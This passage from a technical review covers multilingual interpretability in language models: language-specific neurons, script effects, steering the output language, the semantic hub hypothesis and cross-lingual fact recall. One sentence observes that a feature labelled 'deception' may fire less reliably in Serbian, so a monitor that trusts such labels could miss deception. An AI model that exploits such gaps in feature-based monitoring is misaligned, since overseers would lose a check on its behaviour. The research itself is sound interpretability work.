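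To test how much the probes depend on shared features, the researchers removed every feature that was in the top 32 for at least two languages. The accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61 per cent. Two languages is a low threshold for calling a feature "multilingual", but removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features still lowered accuracy to 64 per cent. The autoencoder is a more serious weakness, because it was trained on mostly English text and may lack separate features for other languages. It still reconstructed other languages fairly well, preserving from 81 per cent of the model's predictive performance in Chinese to 93 per cent in French.

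Removing features from a probe shows which features the probe relies on, but not whether the model itself uses them. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held a single feature at a multiple of its highest normal activation. They then ran the finished translation through the unmodified model and used the probes to check whether the intended property had changed, for example from present to past tense. Changing one feature was often enough and rarely altered other grammatical properties, though for some concepts it was often not enough. The strength had to be tuned for each concept and language, and strong settings sometimes made the model repeat one token endlessly. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote, so recognising a plural and producing one may rely on partly different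 features.

### Neurons for one language

Other researchers have instead looked for components that are active in one language and quiet in the rest. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through Llama-2 and other models. For each MLP neuron, they recorded the fraction of each language's tokens on which its activation was above zero. They then rescaled these fractions to add up to 1 and computed their entropy, which they call language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They looked for neurons with low values, whereas Harrasse and colleagues later used high values of a similar score to find multilingual features. For example, a neuron that is active on 60 per cent of Hindi tokens and 5 per cent of English and Chinese ones has normalised values of 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07, and an entropy of 0.51. A neuron active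 on 60 per cent of tokens in all three languages has the maximum entropy, 1.10. Tang, Luo and colleagues kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also required a high activation rate in at least one language, because a neuron that was active on only two tokens, both Hindi, would have an entropy of zero. In Llama-2-70B the required rate was 51.5 per cent of tokens.

This left about 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons. Most languages had 5,000 to 6,000 each, but English had 836. The second layer held about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 held only about 100 each, and the last four layers held more than 1,000 each. The hidden states of translated texts were most alike in the layers with the fewest of these neurons.

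When the researchers set the French neurons to zero, the average score GPT-4 gave the model's French answers, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.19 to 2.50, and the score for Spanish answers fell from 3.51 to 2.29. With the Simplified Chinese neurons switched off, the model answered a question about climbing Mount Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. Its first sentence had the same wording as before, but in Traditional characters. In this one example, the neurons seem to be tied more to the script than to the Chinese language.

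### Hindi in Latin letters

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* tests whether language-associated units respond to a language itself or to its script. The study used a standard program to convert text in Hindi, Russian, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters. It then used LAPE to select language-associated neurons twice, once with the native script and once with the romanized text, and did the same for sparse autoencoder features. If the units selected for Hindi represented the language regardless of script, the two selections should largely overlap.

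In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the sets of selected units was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanized text and English was close to zero. The units selected for romanized Hindi therefore differed from those for both English and Hindi in its usual script. Even removing the accents from the romanized text changed many of the selected units. For neurons, the overlap rose to about 0.3 in the middle layers, while for sparse features it stayed low throughout. Gemma-2-2B and two larger models gave similar results. An overlap of 0.3 is still far above chance, since it means that each of two equal-sized sets shares 46 per cent of its members with the other.

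Scrambling word order changed which units were selected much less. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai or Korean, the overlap with the original selection often exceeded 0.7. The units seem to depend more on letters and tokens than on sentence structure.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers then took the neurons that LAPE had selected for Hindi only when it was written in its native script, and replaced their activations with the averages for English. The model's output switched to fluent English. The same replacement in neurons selected under both scripts changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only about 5 per cent. These neurons also carried the most information about a language's family, syntax and sound system. So the neurons that are selected whichever script is used are the ones most closely tied to the language itself.

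### Serbian in two scripts

Romanized Hindi produced by a program is an unusual kind of text, and a model may treat it differently because it is unfamiliar. Serbian avoids this problem. Its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in both Serbian scripts, Russian and English. For each one, he took the hidden state at the last token in every layer of Gemma-3-27B and counted all active features, with no selection for language. The autoencoders have about 10 to 20 features active at a time, so the last column converts each average overlap into shared features for two sets of 15:

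| Comparison | What differs | Overlap | Shared out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | script | 0.73 | 13 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 | 12 |
| Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic | language | 0.50 | 10 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | script, wording and language | 0.39 | 8 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian one | all of these and meaning | 0.13 | 3 |

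Changing the script mattered less than rewording the sentence. The overlap between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, which is the same in every version and probably raises all the figures. The full stop can't explain the gap between 0.39 and 0.13, because unrelated sentences end in one too.

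Karne's main question was whether the labels that people use for features hold in other languages. Neuronpedia displays short descriptions that a language model has written after reading the passages on which a feature is most active. He chose features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had a label describing content, then checked how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

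| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The test favours English and Russian, because those versions resemble the sentences used to choose the features. The two Serbian scripts can be compared fairly, and at layer 53 the features failed to respond to the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as to the Latin one. Every feature in the test had already responded to Russian, so the Cyrillic alphabet itself is not the problem. Karne suspects that the model's training data contained little Serbian in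 Cyrillic. Serbian accounts for less than 0.3 per cent of web pages, and by one estimate about 30 per cent of Serbian usage is in Cyrillic. A feature's failure to respond doesn't prove that the model lost the meaning, because a more general feature, such as one for sport, may have been active instead.

A feature labelled "deception" may miss deception more often in Serbian than in English, and people who use such features to monitor a model could not tell this from the label.

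### One word in three forms

The Hindi word किताबें means "books". It is plural and feminine, and in Latin letters it is *kitābeṁ*. If the published results held for this word, the features would behave roughly as follows:

| Feature | किताबें | *kitābeṁ* | "books" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning "book" | active | active, less reliably | active |
| Plural | active | active if the model recognises the word | active |
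| Feminine gender | active | active if the model recognises the word | inactive |
| Hindi in its native script | active | mostly inactive | inactive |
| Romanized Hindi | mostly inactive | active | inactive |
| English text | inactive | inactive | active, but few exist |

The row for meaning follows Karne's results, but the rare form is romanized Hindi instead of Serbian Cyrillic. The rows for number and gender follow Brinkmann and colleagues, who did not test romanized text. The last three rows follow the two studies that used LAPE. All the rows can be true of the same model.

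The romanization study could hardly have found the features in the first three rows. A neuron for "book" is active in every language, so its entropy is high and LAPE discards it. It also fails the requirement to be active on half of the tokens, since no ordinary text is about books that often. The rule for sparse features is stricter and admits only those active in at least 98 per cent of the texts in some language, which excludes a feature for any single topic. A model could therefore represent every meaning identically in both scripts and still show no overlap between the selected units. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) similarly concludes that the neurons needed for comprehension and reasoning are ones that its search did not classify as language-specific.

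The script findings therefore don't contradict shared meaning. They mostly concern different features, and to some extent different layers, since language-specific neurons are concentrated near the two ends of the model and shared features in the middle. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* accepts that shared meaning can coexist with script-specific units. It also claims that models process different scripts through disjoint subspaces, but a study of selected units can't support a claim that broad, and Karne's overlap of 0.73 counts against it. However, features for content also depend on script by layer 53. Neither study made a direct comparison, which would mean applying LAPE to Serbian in its two scripts and counting all active features on romanized Hindi.

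### Switching the output language

If language-specific units are separate from meaning, changing them should change the language of an answer and leave its content alone. Tang and colleagues tried this on a common fault of Llama-2, which often replied in English to questions in other languages. They raised the neurons for the language of the question to their average activation on text in that language:

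| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, before | 87% | 73% | 81% | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| Right language, after | 99% | 90% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Quality, before | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Quality, after | 4.57 | 4.35 | 4.02 | 3.57 | 4.28 | 2.91 |

Only Vietnamese lost quality, and only slightly. This was an easy case, because the question was already in the desired language. A harder test used a Spanish question about managing time. With the Spanish neurons turned off and the Chinese ones turned on, the model answered in fluent Chinese, except that the first word was the English "Time".

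Newer methods need far fewer components and less data. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) start with 100 sentences in one language and keep the sparse features that are active in all of them. Features for particular topics drop out at this step, but features for spaces and punctuation remain. To remove those, they feed the model random tokens and discard every feature that these also activate consistently. Fewer than five features per language usually remain. Removing the top two at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B made the model worse at predicting that language and hardly affected the others, with the largest effects in late layers. Harrasse and colleagues also found language features in the late layers of their small models.

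English was again the exception. It had very few features of its own, and removing them had almost no effect, as one would expect of a default language. This may help explain why Qian and Scherrer could not switch Gemma's output to English by editing a few features.

To steer a model, Wong and colleagues add up the directions of a language's features and inject the sum at one layer. Their main test asks for a translation from English into "a target language" without naming it, so the injected vector has to supply the choice. The score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, for those outputs. These are averages over twelve languages:

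| Model | No steering | Difference of averages | LangFIR | Language named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.8 | 15.3 | 15.5 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6 | 23.9 | 26.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 34.7 |

A combined score of 24 could mean that 80 per cent of outputs were in the right language with a BLEU of 30, or that all of them were with a BLEU of 24, so it should not be read as a success rate. LangFIR did slightly better than the difference between average states, which requires text in several languages, but naming the language in the prompt worked better than every kind of steering. LangFIR did better than the prompt when the models had to read an English passage and answer a question about it in another language. It averaged 19.4 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 10.8 for the prompt, because the prompted models mostly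 answered in English despite the instruction.

The side effects of steering depend largely on the layer. *Multilingual Steering by Design* argues that steering is too unspecific at layers where languages share most of their structure, and that at layers where languages are most distinct, the model often can't recover fluent text afterwards. To find a layer in between, the researchers make one steering vector per language and compute the correlations between all pairs. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues, is the share of the variation along a single common direction. They steer at the layers where this share is one half. With 21 languages and the same correlation $r$ between every pair, the share is $(1 + 20r)/21$, which equals one half when $r = 0.475$. At such a layer, the vectors for French and Turkish still have much in common. On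 Gemma-2-9B, autoencoders trained on many languages gave better control and better text than ones trained only on English. The gains were smaller on Llama-3.1-8B.

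## The semantic hub: one space for languages, code, images and sound

Many models process computer code and arithmetic as well as human languages, and some accept photographs or recordings. A picture of a dog and the word "dog" look even less alike than किताबें and "books", so spelling or script could hardly explain a representation they share. In November 2024, Wu, Yu and colleagues proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model represents all its data types in one space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together.

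The name comes from neuroscience. Patterson and colleagues' 2007 hub-and-spoke model describes human semantic memory, the memory for what words and things mean. The spokes are brain regions that specialise in sight, sound and other senses, and a central hub in the anterior temporal lobe integrates their information. In a language model, the middle layers would be the hub, which extends the shared-concept hypothesis from languages to every data type. The analogy is loose because Chinese and Python pass through the same layers and have no spokes of their own.

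### Two claims

Let $M(x)$ be the hidden state for an input $x$, such as a Chinese sentence. Let $y$ be its English translation and $u$ an unrelated English sentence. The first claim is that

$$\cos(M(x), M(y)) > \cos(M(x), M(u)).$$

The second claim applies to models with a dominant language. It holds that the shared space can be decoded in that language, even when neither the input nor the output is in it. Write $e(t)$ for the row of the unembedding that belongs to token $t$. After the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", the middle-layer state of an English-centred model should satisfy

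$$M(x)\cdot e(\text{write}) > M(x)\cdot e(\text{写}),$$

where 写 is the Chinese for "write". This is the usual logit-lens comparison. A model could satisfy the first inequality and fail the second if its shared states resembled no language's words.

The first inequality is weaker than the idea behind it, which is that $M(x)$ and $M(y)$ are nearly the same. Wu and colleagues use a relative test because raw similarities are hard to interpret in thousands of dimensions. To see what the test measures, suppose that every state has length 1 and is the sum of a part for its data type and a part for its meaning, so that $M(x) = c_1 + m$, $M(y) = c_2 + m$ and $M(u) = c_2 + m'$. If the meaning parts are at right angles to each other and to the data-type parts, then

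$$M(x)\cdot M(y) - M(x)\cdot M(u) = \lVert m\rVert^2.$$

The gain in similarity from a matching pair over a non-matching one is the share of the state's squared length that encodes the shared meaning. Any gain above zero rules out completely separate spaces, but if the gain is small, the states could still differ mostly by data type.

The gains below come from curves in the version that Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, so they are approximate:

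| Data types | Matching pairs | Models | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and English | 5,260 translated sentences | Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2, BLOOM | 0.25 |
| Sums in digits and in words | 1,123 expressions | Llama-2, Llama-3 | 0.2 |
| Photographs and captions | 1,000 photographs | LLaVA, Chameleon | 0.04 |
| Sounds and labels | 1,000 ten-second clips | SALMONN | 0.05 |

By the simplified formula, the representations of a sentence and its translation share about 25% of their squared length, and those of a photograph and its caption share about 4%.

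### Chinese and English

Wu and colleagues appended "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, to each sentence in the pairs and took the state of the last token. Without this phrase, English-centred models tended to switch back to English after a complete Chinese sentence. The raw cosine similarity between translations exceeded 0.8, and its margin over unrelated sentences was largest in the middle layers of all four models.

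To test the second claim, the researchers gave Llama-3 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia and used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the next Chinese word and its English translation. In the early layers, neither word's probability was above chance. From layer 17 until layer 31 of 32, the English word was more probable. The comparison used only words that were single tokens in both languages, such as 今天 ("today").

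A broader test covered the whole vocabulary. The researchers estimated from web text how strongly each token $w$ points to a language $z$, then weighted these estimates by the lens's probabilities:

$$P(z \mid h) \propto \sum_w P(z \mid w)\, p_{\text{lens}}(w \mid h).$$

Both Llama models favoured English in the middle layers when given Chinese text. Baichuan-2, whose dominant language is Chinese, favoured Chinese when given English text. BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages, did not clearly favour any language, and the tokens closest to its states were mostly symbols without a clear meaning.

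BLOOM therefore supports the first claim but not the second. The logit lens works poorly on this model, so it may have missed a dominant language. But Harrasse and colleagues, who used features instead of a lens, also found shared middle layers without a dominant language. The two claims are best treated as separate findings.

### Sums, programs and logical formulas

"5+3" predictably resembles "five plus three", because "5" and "five" already have similar vectors before the first layer. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared 13,293 pairs of expressions that had the same value but used different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six". These were more similar than pairs with different values. However, a model that represented only the rough size of the numbers might produce the same result, because the test used numbers of up to two digits. "5+3" and "two plus six" contain only small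 numbers, while most of the pairs with different values include a larger one.

The logit lens did not show English words leading in arithmetic. When Llama-3 had to complete a sum, the digit and the English number word had similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the digit dominated. English words would not be an obvious medium for arithmetic, since number words can map awkwardly to quantities. Wu and colleagues give the example of the Danish word for 92, which is built as $2 + (5 - 0.5) \times 20$.

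They could not run the similarity test on code, because a program and its description correspond too loosely. Instead, they applied the logit lens to Llama-2 as it read MBPP, a set of 974 short Python programs. After `[1.0, 2.0,` the program needs another number, but someone writing an English list might continue with "and". At 6,923 such commas, the middle layers favoured "and" over the token that followed, and also over "or" and "not". "And" is far more common than "or" or "not", which may explain some of its lead over them.

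Python's `range(start, end)` function counts from one number to another, and a program that calls it fills in values such as 0 and 10 for the two arguments. In the early and middle layers, the model's state just before an argument was mostly closer to the argument's name, such as "start", than to its value, even though the name usually appeared nowhere in the program. The test compared only the name with the value, so it can't show whether the state was closer to "start" than to "end".

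The test that best controlled for shared words appears only in the 2024 version. It paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with logical formulas that list the seller, the recipient and the thing sold. For comparison, Wu and colleagues swapped the two names in the formula, which kept every word but made the meaning wrong. Over 2,233 sentences, in the Llama models, the correct formula was still more similar to the sentence than the swapped one was. BLOOM did little better than chance.

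### Images and sound

A vision-language model cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector that takes the place of a token, so the researchers could apply the logit lens to patches. They showed LLaVA solid red, green, blue or black images. At the best layers, the closest vocabulary token was the correct colour word for more than 20 per cent of the patches. The prompt asked about the colour before the image, so the patches could attend to the word "color". This may have made colour words more likely in general, but it can't explain why the lens showed "red" for a red image.

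Photographs gave weaker signals. In LLaVA, the nouns of the matching caption reached a probability of around 4 per cent. In Chameleon they reached only about 0.06 per cent, but still more than the nouns of an unrelated caption. When Wu and colleagues used the name of the object in each image patch instead of the caption nouns, Chameleon favoured the right name at only one layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

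SALMONN, a model that takes audio and text, processed clips with labels such as "duck quacking". It gave the words of the right label an average probability of about 0.02 per cent, higher than for the words of a random label. Spreading probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give each token 0.003 per cent. The average understates the match because some labels contain words such as "on" and "with", which sounds are unlikely to evoke.

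### An encoder attached to a finished language model

LLaVA and SALMONN each started as a finished language model. Their developers attached a separate encoder for images or sound and trained a connection between the encoder and the language model so that the language model would produce the right text. The easiest way to make a language model answer "red" is to place red patches where it already represents the word "red". That images and words are close together in LLaVA may therefore show that a connection can learn to translate images into an existing space of word meanings. It is much weaker evidence that a model forms a common space by itself when it learns from images and text together.

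Wu and colleagues point out that neither of their vision-language models was trained directly to give images and their captions similar representations, unlike CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI. But LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, so some of the similarity probably predates LLaVA. This matters for the broader idea that models develop a semantic hub because it uses limited capacity efficiently, but not for whether LLaVA now uses a shared space.

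Chameleon is the better test because Meta trained it on images and text together. It passed the similarity test with captions, which supports the first claim, but its states hardly decoded to English words. This may be because Chameleon also generates images, so at each patch it has to predict the next piece of the image, and an English word is less useful for that. Results from a single model with 7 billion parameters are limited evidence either way.

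### Agreement between different models

The semantic hub hypothesis is easy to confuse with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). Huh and colleagues argue that separate models come to represent data in similar ways. As vision models and language models grow, the distances between images in a vision model increasingly match the distances between the corresponding texts in a language model. They suggest that all of these models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and they name this shared model after Plato's ideal forms.

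The following invented vectors satisfy one hypothesis and violate the other:

| Input | Vector |
|---|---|
| Picture of a dog | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| Picture of a cat | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) |
| "dog" | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| "cat" | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |

The two pictures have a cosine of 0.96, and so do the two words. If the pictures and words came from different models, comparing their distances would show perfect agreement. But every picture is at right angles to every word, so a single model that produced all four would have no semantic hub. A researcher could line up the two sets by rotating one, but a model's layers can't treat them as the same thing without such a step. Wu and colleagues stress that the states in their experiments match without any transformation. The Platonic hypothesis might help explain why attaching an encoder works so well, because a simple connection is enough if images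 and texts are already arranged alike.

The evidence for agreement between models is disputed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. In language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones. The average CKA, the measure based on patterns of distances, was 0.864 before training and 0.612 after. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the shared architecture. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to the account of this challenge in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the apparent agreement may be chance correlation.

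Similarity that comes from the architecture alone is less of a problem for the semantic hub, because the unmatched pairs act as a control. If an untrained network makes all inputs look alike, it does so for both matched and unmatched pairs, so the difference between them stays near zero. Shared names or digits could still make matched pairs look more alike than unmatched ones, so the test with swapped names is valuable.

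### Changing a sum with English words

Similar states could be a by-product of training that later layers ignore. To test whether models use the shared space, Wu and colleagues tried using directions taken from English to change the output for another data type.

Given "4=1+", Llama-3 normally writes "3". The researchers wanted it to write "2". They ran the model on English prefixes that determine the next number, such as "Eight equals to five plus", where the next word is "three", and took the state of the last token. They then added the difference between the states for "two" and "three" to the state at the plus sign of the original sum, at layer 25:

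$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{two}} - h_{\text{three}}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "3" has a score of 9 and "2" a score of 6, and that each unit of $\alpha$ lowers the score for "3" by 2 and raises the score for "2" by 2. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the scores are 8 and 7, so the model still writes "3". At $\alpha = 1$ they are 7 and 8, which makes "2" more likely, with a probability of 73 per cent if only these two are compared. The model then writes "2" followed by "+1", which gives "4=1+2+1". At the best strength, more than 90 per cent of 846 sums changed in this way, to a smaller number followed by "+1".

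A direction from English text can thus control which digit the model writes. Once the model has written "2", "4=1+2" is part of its input, and "+1" completes the equation correctly whatever caused the "2". The "+1" therefore doesn't show that the steering changed the model's reasoning, although Wu and colleagues take it as a sign that it did. In Llama-2, they made the change at layer 30 of 32, where the model's output is nearly determined.

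### Other languages and data types

For Spanish and Chinese text, the researchers used the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad", or their equivalents in the language of the text. They added it at layer 17 while the model continued 1,000 passages in each language. The table gives the average score from a sentiment classifier, where higher means more positive:

| Model and text | Intended shift | Unsteered | Vector from the text's language | Vector from English |
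|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Spanish | down | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3, Spanish | up | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Llama-3, Chinese | down | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3, Chinese | up | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.179 |
| Llama-2, Spanish | down | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.097 |
| Llama-2, Spanish | up | 0.144 | 0.164 | 0.149 |
| Llama-2, Chinese | down | 0.223 | 0.117 | 0.156 |
| Llama-2, Chinese | up | 0.223 | 0.359 | 0.227 |

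Wu and colleagues' evidence for steering across languages is weaker than their phrase "consistently successful" suggests. The English vectors moved the score in the intended direction all eight times, but four of the shifts were no larger than 0.005. Judging by the variation over ten runs, only the two downward shifts in Llama-2 exceed twice their standard error. Vectors from the text's own language were also unreliable. The Chinese vector lowered the score in Llama-3 when it should have raised it. In Llama-2 it raised the score by a large amount, but the text was badly damaged. Schut and colleagues' topic vectors are better evidence that English directions work in other languages.

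For code, the researchers took 159 calls of the form `range(n)` and tried to get Llama-2 to write `range(0, n)`, which includes the start value 0. They added the unembedding row for "start" minus the row for "end" at the opening bracket, and up to 67 per cent of the calls changed as intended. However, the two forms mean the same in Python, and Llama-3 usually writes the longer one without steering. The researchers report no comparison with a vector from unrelated words, so it is hard to tell how much the effect depended on the meaning of "start".

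In the image experiment, Wu and colleagues gave Chameleon pictures with two colours. From a chosen layer upwards, they replaced the states of all patches of one colour with the unembedding row for a new colour word minus the row for the old one. They then asked the model which colours were in the picture. An answer counted only if it named both the new colour and the unchanged one, so a general push towards the new word would not have been enough. At the best layer, the model succeeded in more than 80 per cent of 48 cases.

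This success rate is high, but the replacement deletes the information the model had taken from the image. A model that kept pictures and words in separate spaces might still answer correctly if it could process an English word at the position of an image patch. Adding a vector to the image state while keeping the rest intact would better test whether the model represents colour the same way in images and words.

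In the audio experiment, researchers played SALMONN 1,000 animal sounds and asked whether each animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they added the vector for another animal's name minus the vector for the correct name. The answers shifted in the intended direction for both mammals and non-mammals, which shows that the effect was more than a bias towards one answer. However, the average probability of "yes" stayed between roughly 0.55 and 0.75 throughout, so even strong steering did not make the model favour "no" on average.

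### A global workspace in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tests a related idea, borrowed from global workspace theory, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other Claude models. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and makes a small selection of their results available to all of them. To look for such a selection in the models, the study uses a Jacobian lens fitted on 1,000 prompts. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens gives a direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

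The lens often showed suitable English words for other data types, such as a picture of a face, code with a bug and the raw sequence of a protein. When the model had to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" after it. Across many such trials, the right value reached the top of the lens in a substantial share of cases, but almost never did without the instruction to calculate. The face, the code and the protein are single examples with no unmatched inputs for comparison, but they come from a much more capable model than LLaVA or Llama-2.

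The study also changed a Chinese answer by editing the model's state along directions for English words. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big"), and the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the amounts of the state along the directions for "big" and "bigger" with the amounts along those for "long" and "longer", and left the rest unchanged. For example, a state with 5 units along "big" and 1 along "long" would have 1 and 5 after the swap. After this edit, the model answered 长 ("long").

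This intervention is more precise than copying a whole state, but it does not prove that the model thinks in English. The direction for "big" is named for its effect on that one English word, but it may also promote 大, as it would if it stood for a shared concept. He and colleagues found that the language a Jacobian lens displays can depend on the text used to fit it.

The directions found by the lens account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the hidden states, but they have a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, then tried to change its answer. They split the vector for each concept into a part made of lens directions, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the first part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared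 with 5 per cent for the remainder. The small gains for photographs and sounds in LLaVA and SALMONN therefore do not prove that the shared part is unimportant.

A further experiment showed a limit to what this shared part controls. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage followed by a question, and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were similar for all eight passages tested. The model evidently used another representation of the language for writing, which the swap did not affect.

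## Facts a model knows in one language and misses in another

Llama-2-7B correctly names Ottawa when asked in English for the capital of Canada, but answers 多伦多 (Toronto) when asked in Chinese. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) traced errors like this one through the model's layers. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested models in 13 languages on 10,000 facts about countries and found similar inconsistencies.

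A shared concept space covers only the middle of the computation, so it can't guarantee the same answer in every language. For the Chinese question, the model has to turn 加拿大 into a representation of Canada, retrieve the capital, and then produce 渥太华, the Chinese name for Ottawa. Any of these steps can fail:

| Failure | What the middle layers hold | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Input | no usable representation of Canada | copying in the state of "Canada" from an English run |
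| Retrieval | Canada and "capital", but not Ottawa | giving the fact in the prompt |
| Output | Ottawa | bypassing or retraining the last layers |

The output step can also produce the right city in the wrong language, "Ottawa" instead of 渥太华.

### Facts from a single Wikipedia

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowledge crosses between languages, using facts that a model has probably seen in only one. Canada's capital would be a poor test because a model has probably seen it in all of them. The team chose Wikipedia articles that existed in one of 12 languages and had no equivalent in the other 11. For example, only the German Wikipedia had an article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German films. The team turned such articles into 384 questions, translated each into the other 11 languages and had people check the results. Models must answer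 without documents or a search engine. A fact with no article in Hindi may still appear in Hindi elsewhere in the training text, so the test can overstate transfer.

The benchmark's transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in another language. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in German, and 39 of those 60 correctly in Hindi too, its score is 65 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Pro, one of the best models in early 2025, scored 65.0 per cent.

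This score penalises a model for being unsure, even if language makes no difference. Suppose a model gets every question right on half of its attempts, in German and Hindi alike. Its transfer score is then only 50 per cent. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, therefore put each question to a model ten times in each language. They fitted the line

$$t = m\,s,$$

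where $s$ is the fraction of correct attempts in the source language and $t$ the average fraction in the others. The slope $m$ is their hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score, which would be 100 per cent for the unsure model. These are results for some of the 20 models they tested on ECLeKTic:

| Model | Accuracy outside the source language | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 78.0% | 84.6% |
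| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 61.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6% | 55.3% | 68.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B knows far fewer of these facts than Claude Opus 4.7 does, but a larger share of what it knows carries over to other languages. Bajpai and colleagues seem too pessimistic in describing progress on ECLeKTic as stalled. When they simply divided the models by the date of their training data, the median HAT score was 65 per cent for the older group and 75 per cent for the newer one.

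### Names that the model may not recognise

Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score ranged from 23.5 per cent for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100 per cent for German facts in Indonesian. Indonesian is unrelated to German but uses the same alphabet. Across all 20 models, Bajpai and colleagues found an average HAT score on ECLeKTic of 79.1 per cent between languages that share a script and 61.7 per cent between those that don't. The averages were almost equal on maths problems (89.6 and 89.1 per cent), and a different script was no disadvantage on academic multiple-choice questions.

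Rare names are a plausible reason why a model misses a fact in one language that it knows in another. A maths problem about eggs uses words the model has seen many times in every language, whereas a question about a minor Brazilian company depends on one name, which looks quite different in Japanese characters. If the model doesn't connect the two spellings, it can't use what it learned from Portuguese text to answer the question. The answer is often a name too, and the model may have to write it in a different script. "Tobias Meister" can stay as it is in Indonesian but must be respelled in Hindi. The effect of script could therefore come from the input, the output or both.

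In Gemini 2.0 Pro, facts from Hindi Wikipedia had an average transfer score of 78.6 per cent, but facts from other languages scored 59.6 per cent when the question was in Hindi. The model could evidently recall facts from Hindi Wikipedia in other languages, so the difficulty seems to lie in understanding Hindi questions or writing Hindi answers.

All of this evidence is indirect because it comes only from the models' answers. Harrasse and colleagues' Arabic example is more direct, because adding the missing features corrected the answer.

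### Is the fact missing or only less certain?

To see where the difficulty lies, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Added to the question | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.3% |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4% |
| The name of the source language | 70.0% |
| The source language and the article's original title | 75.8% |
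| The relevant text in the source language | 96.0% |

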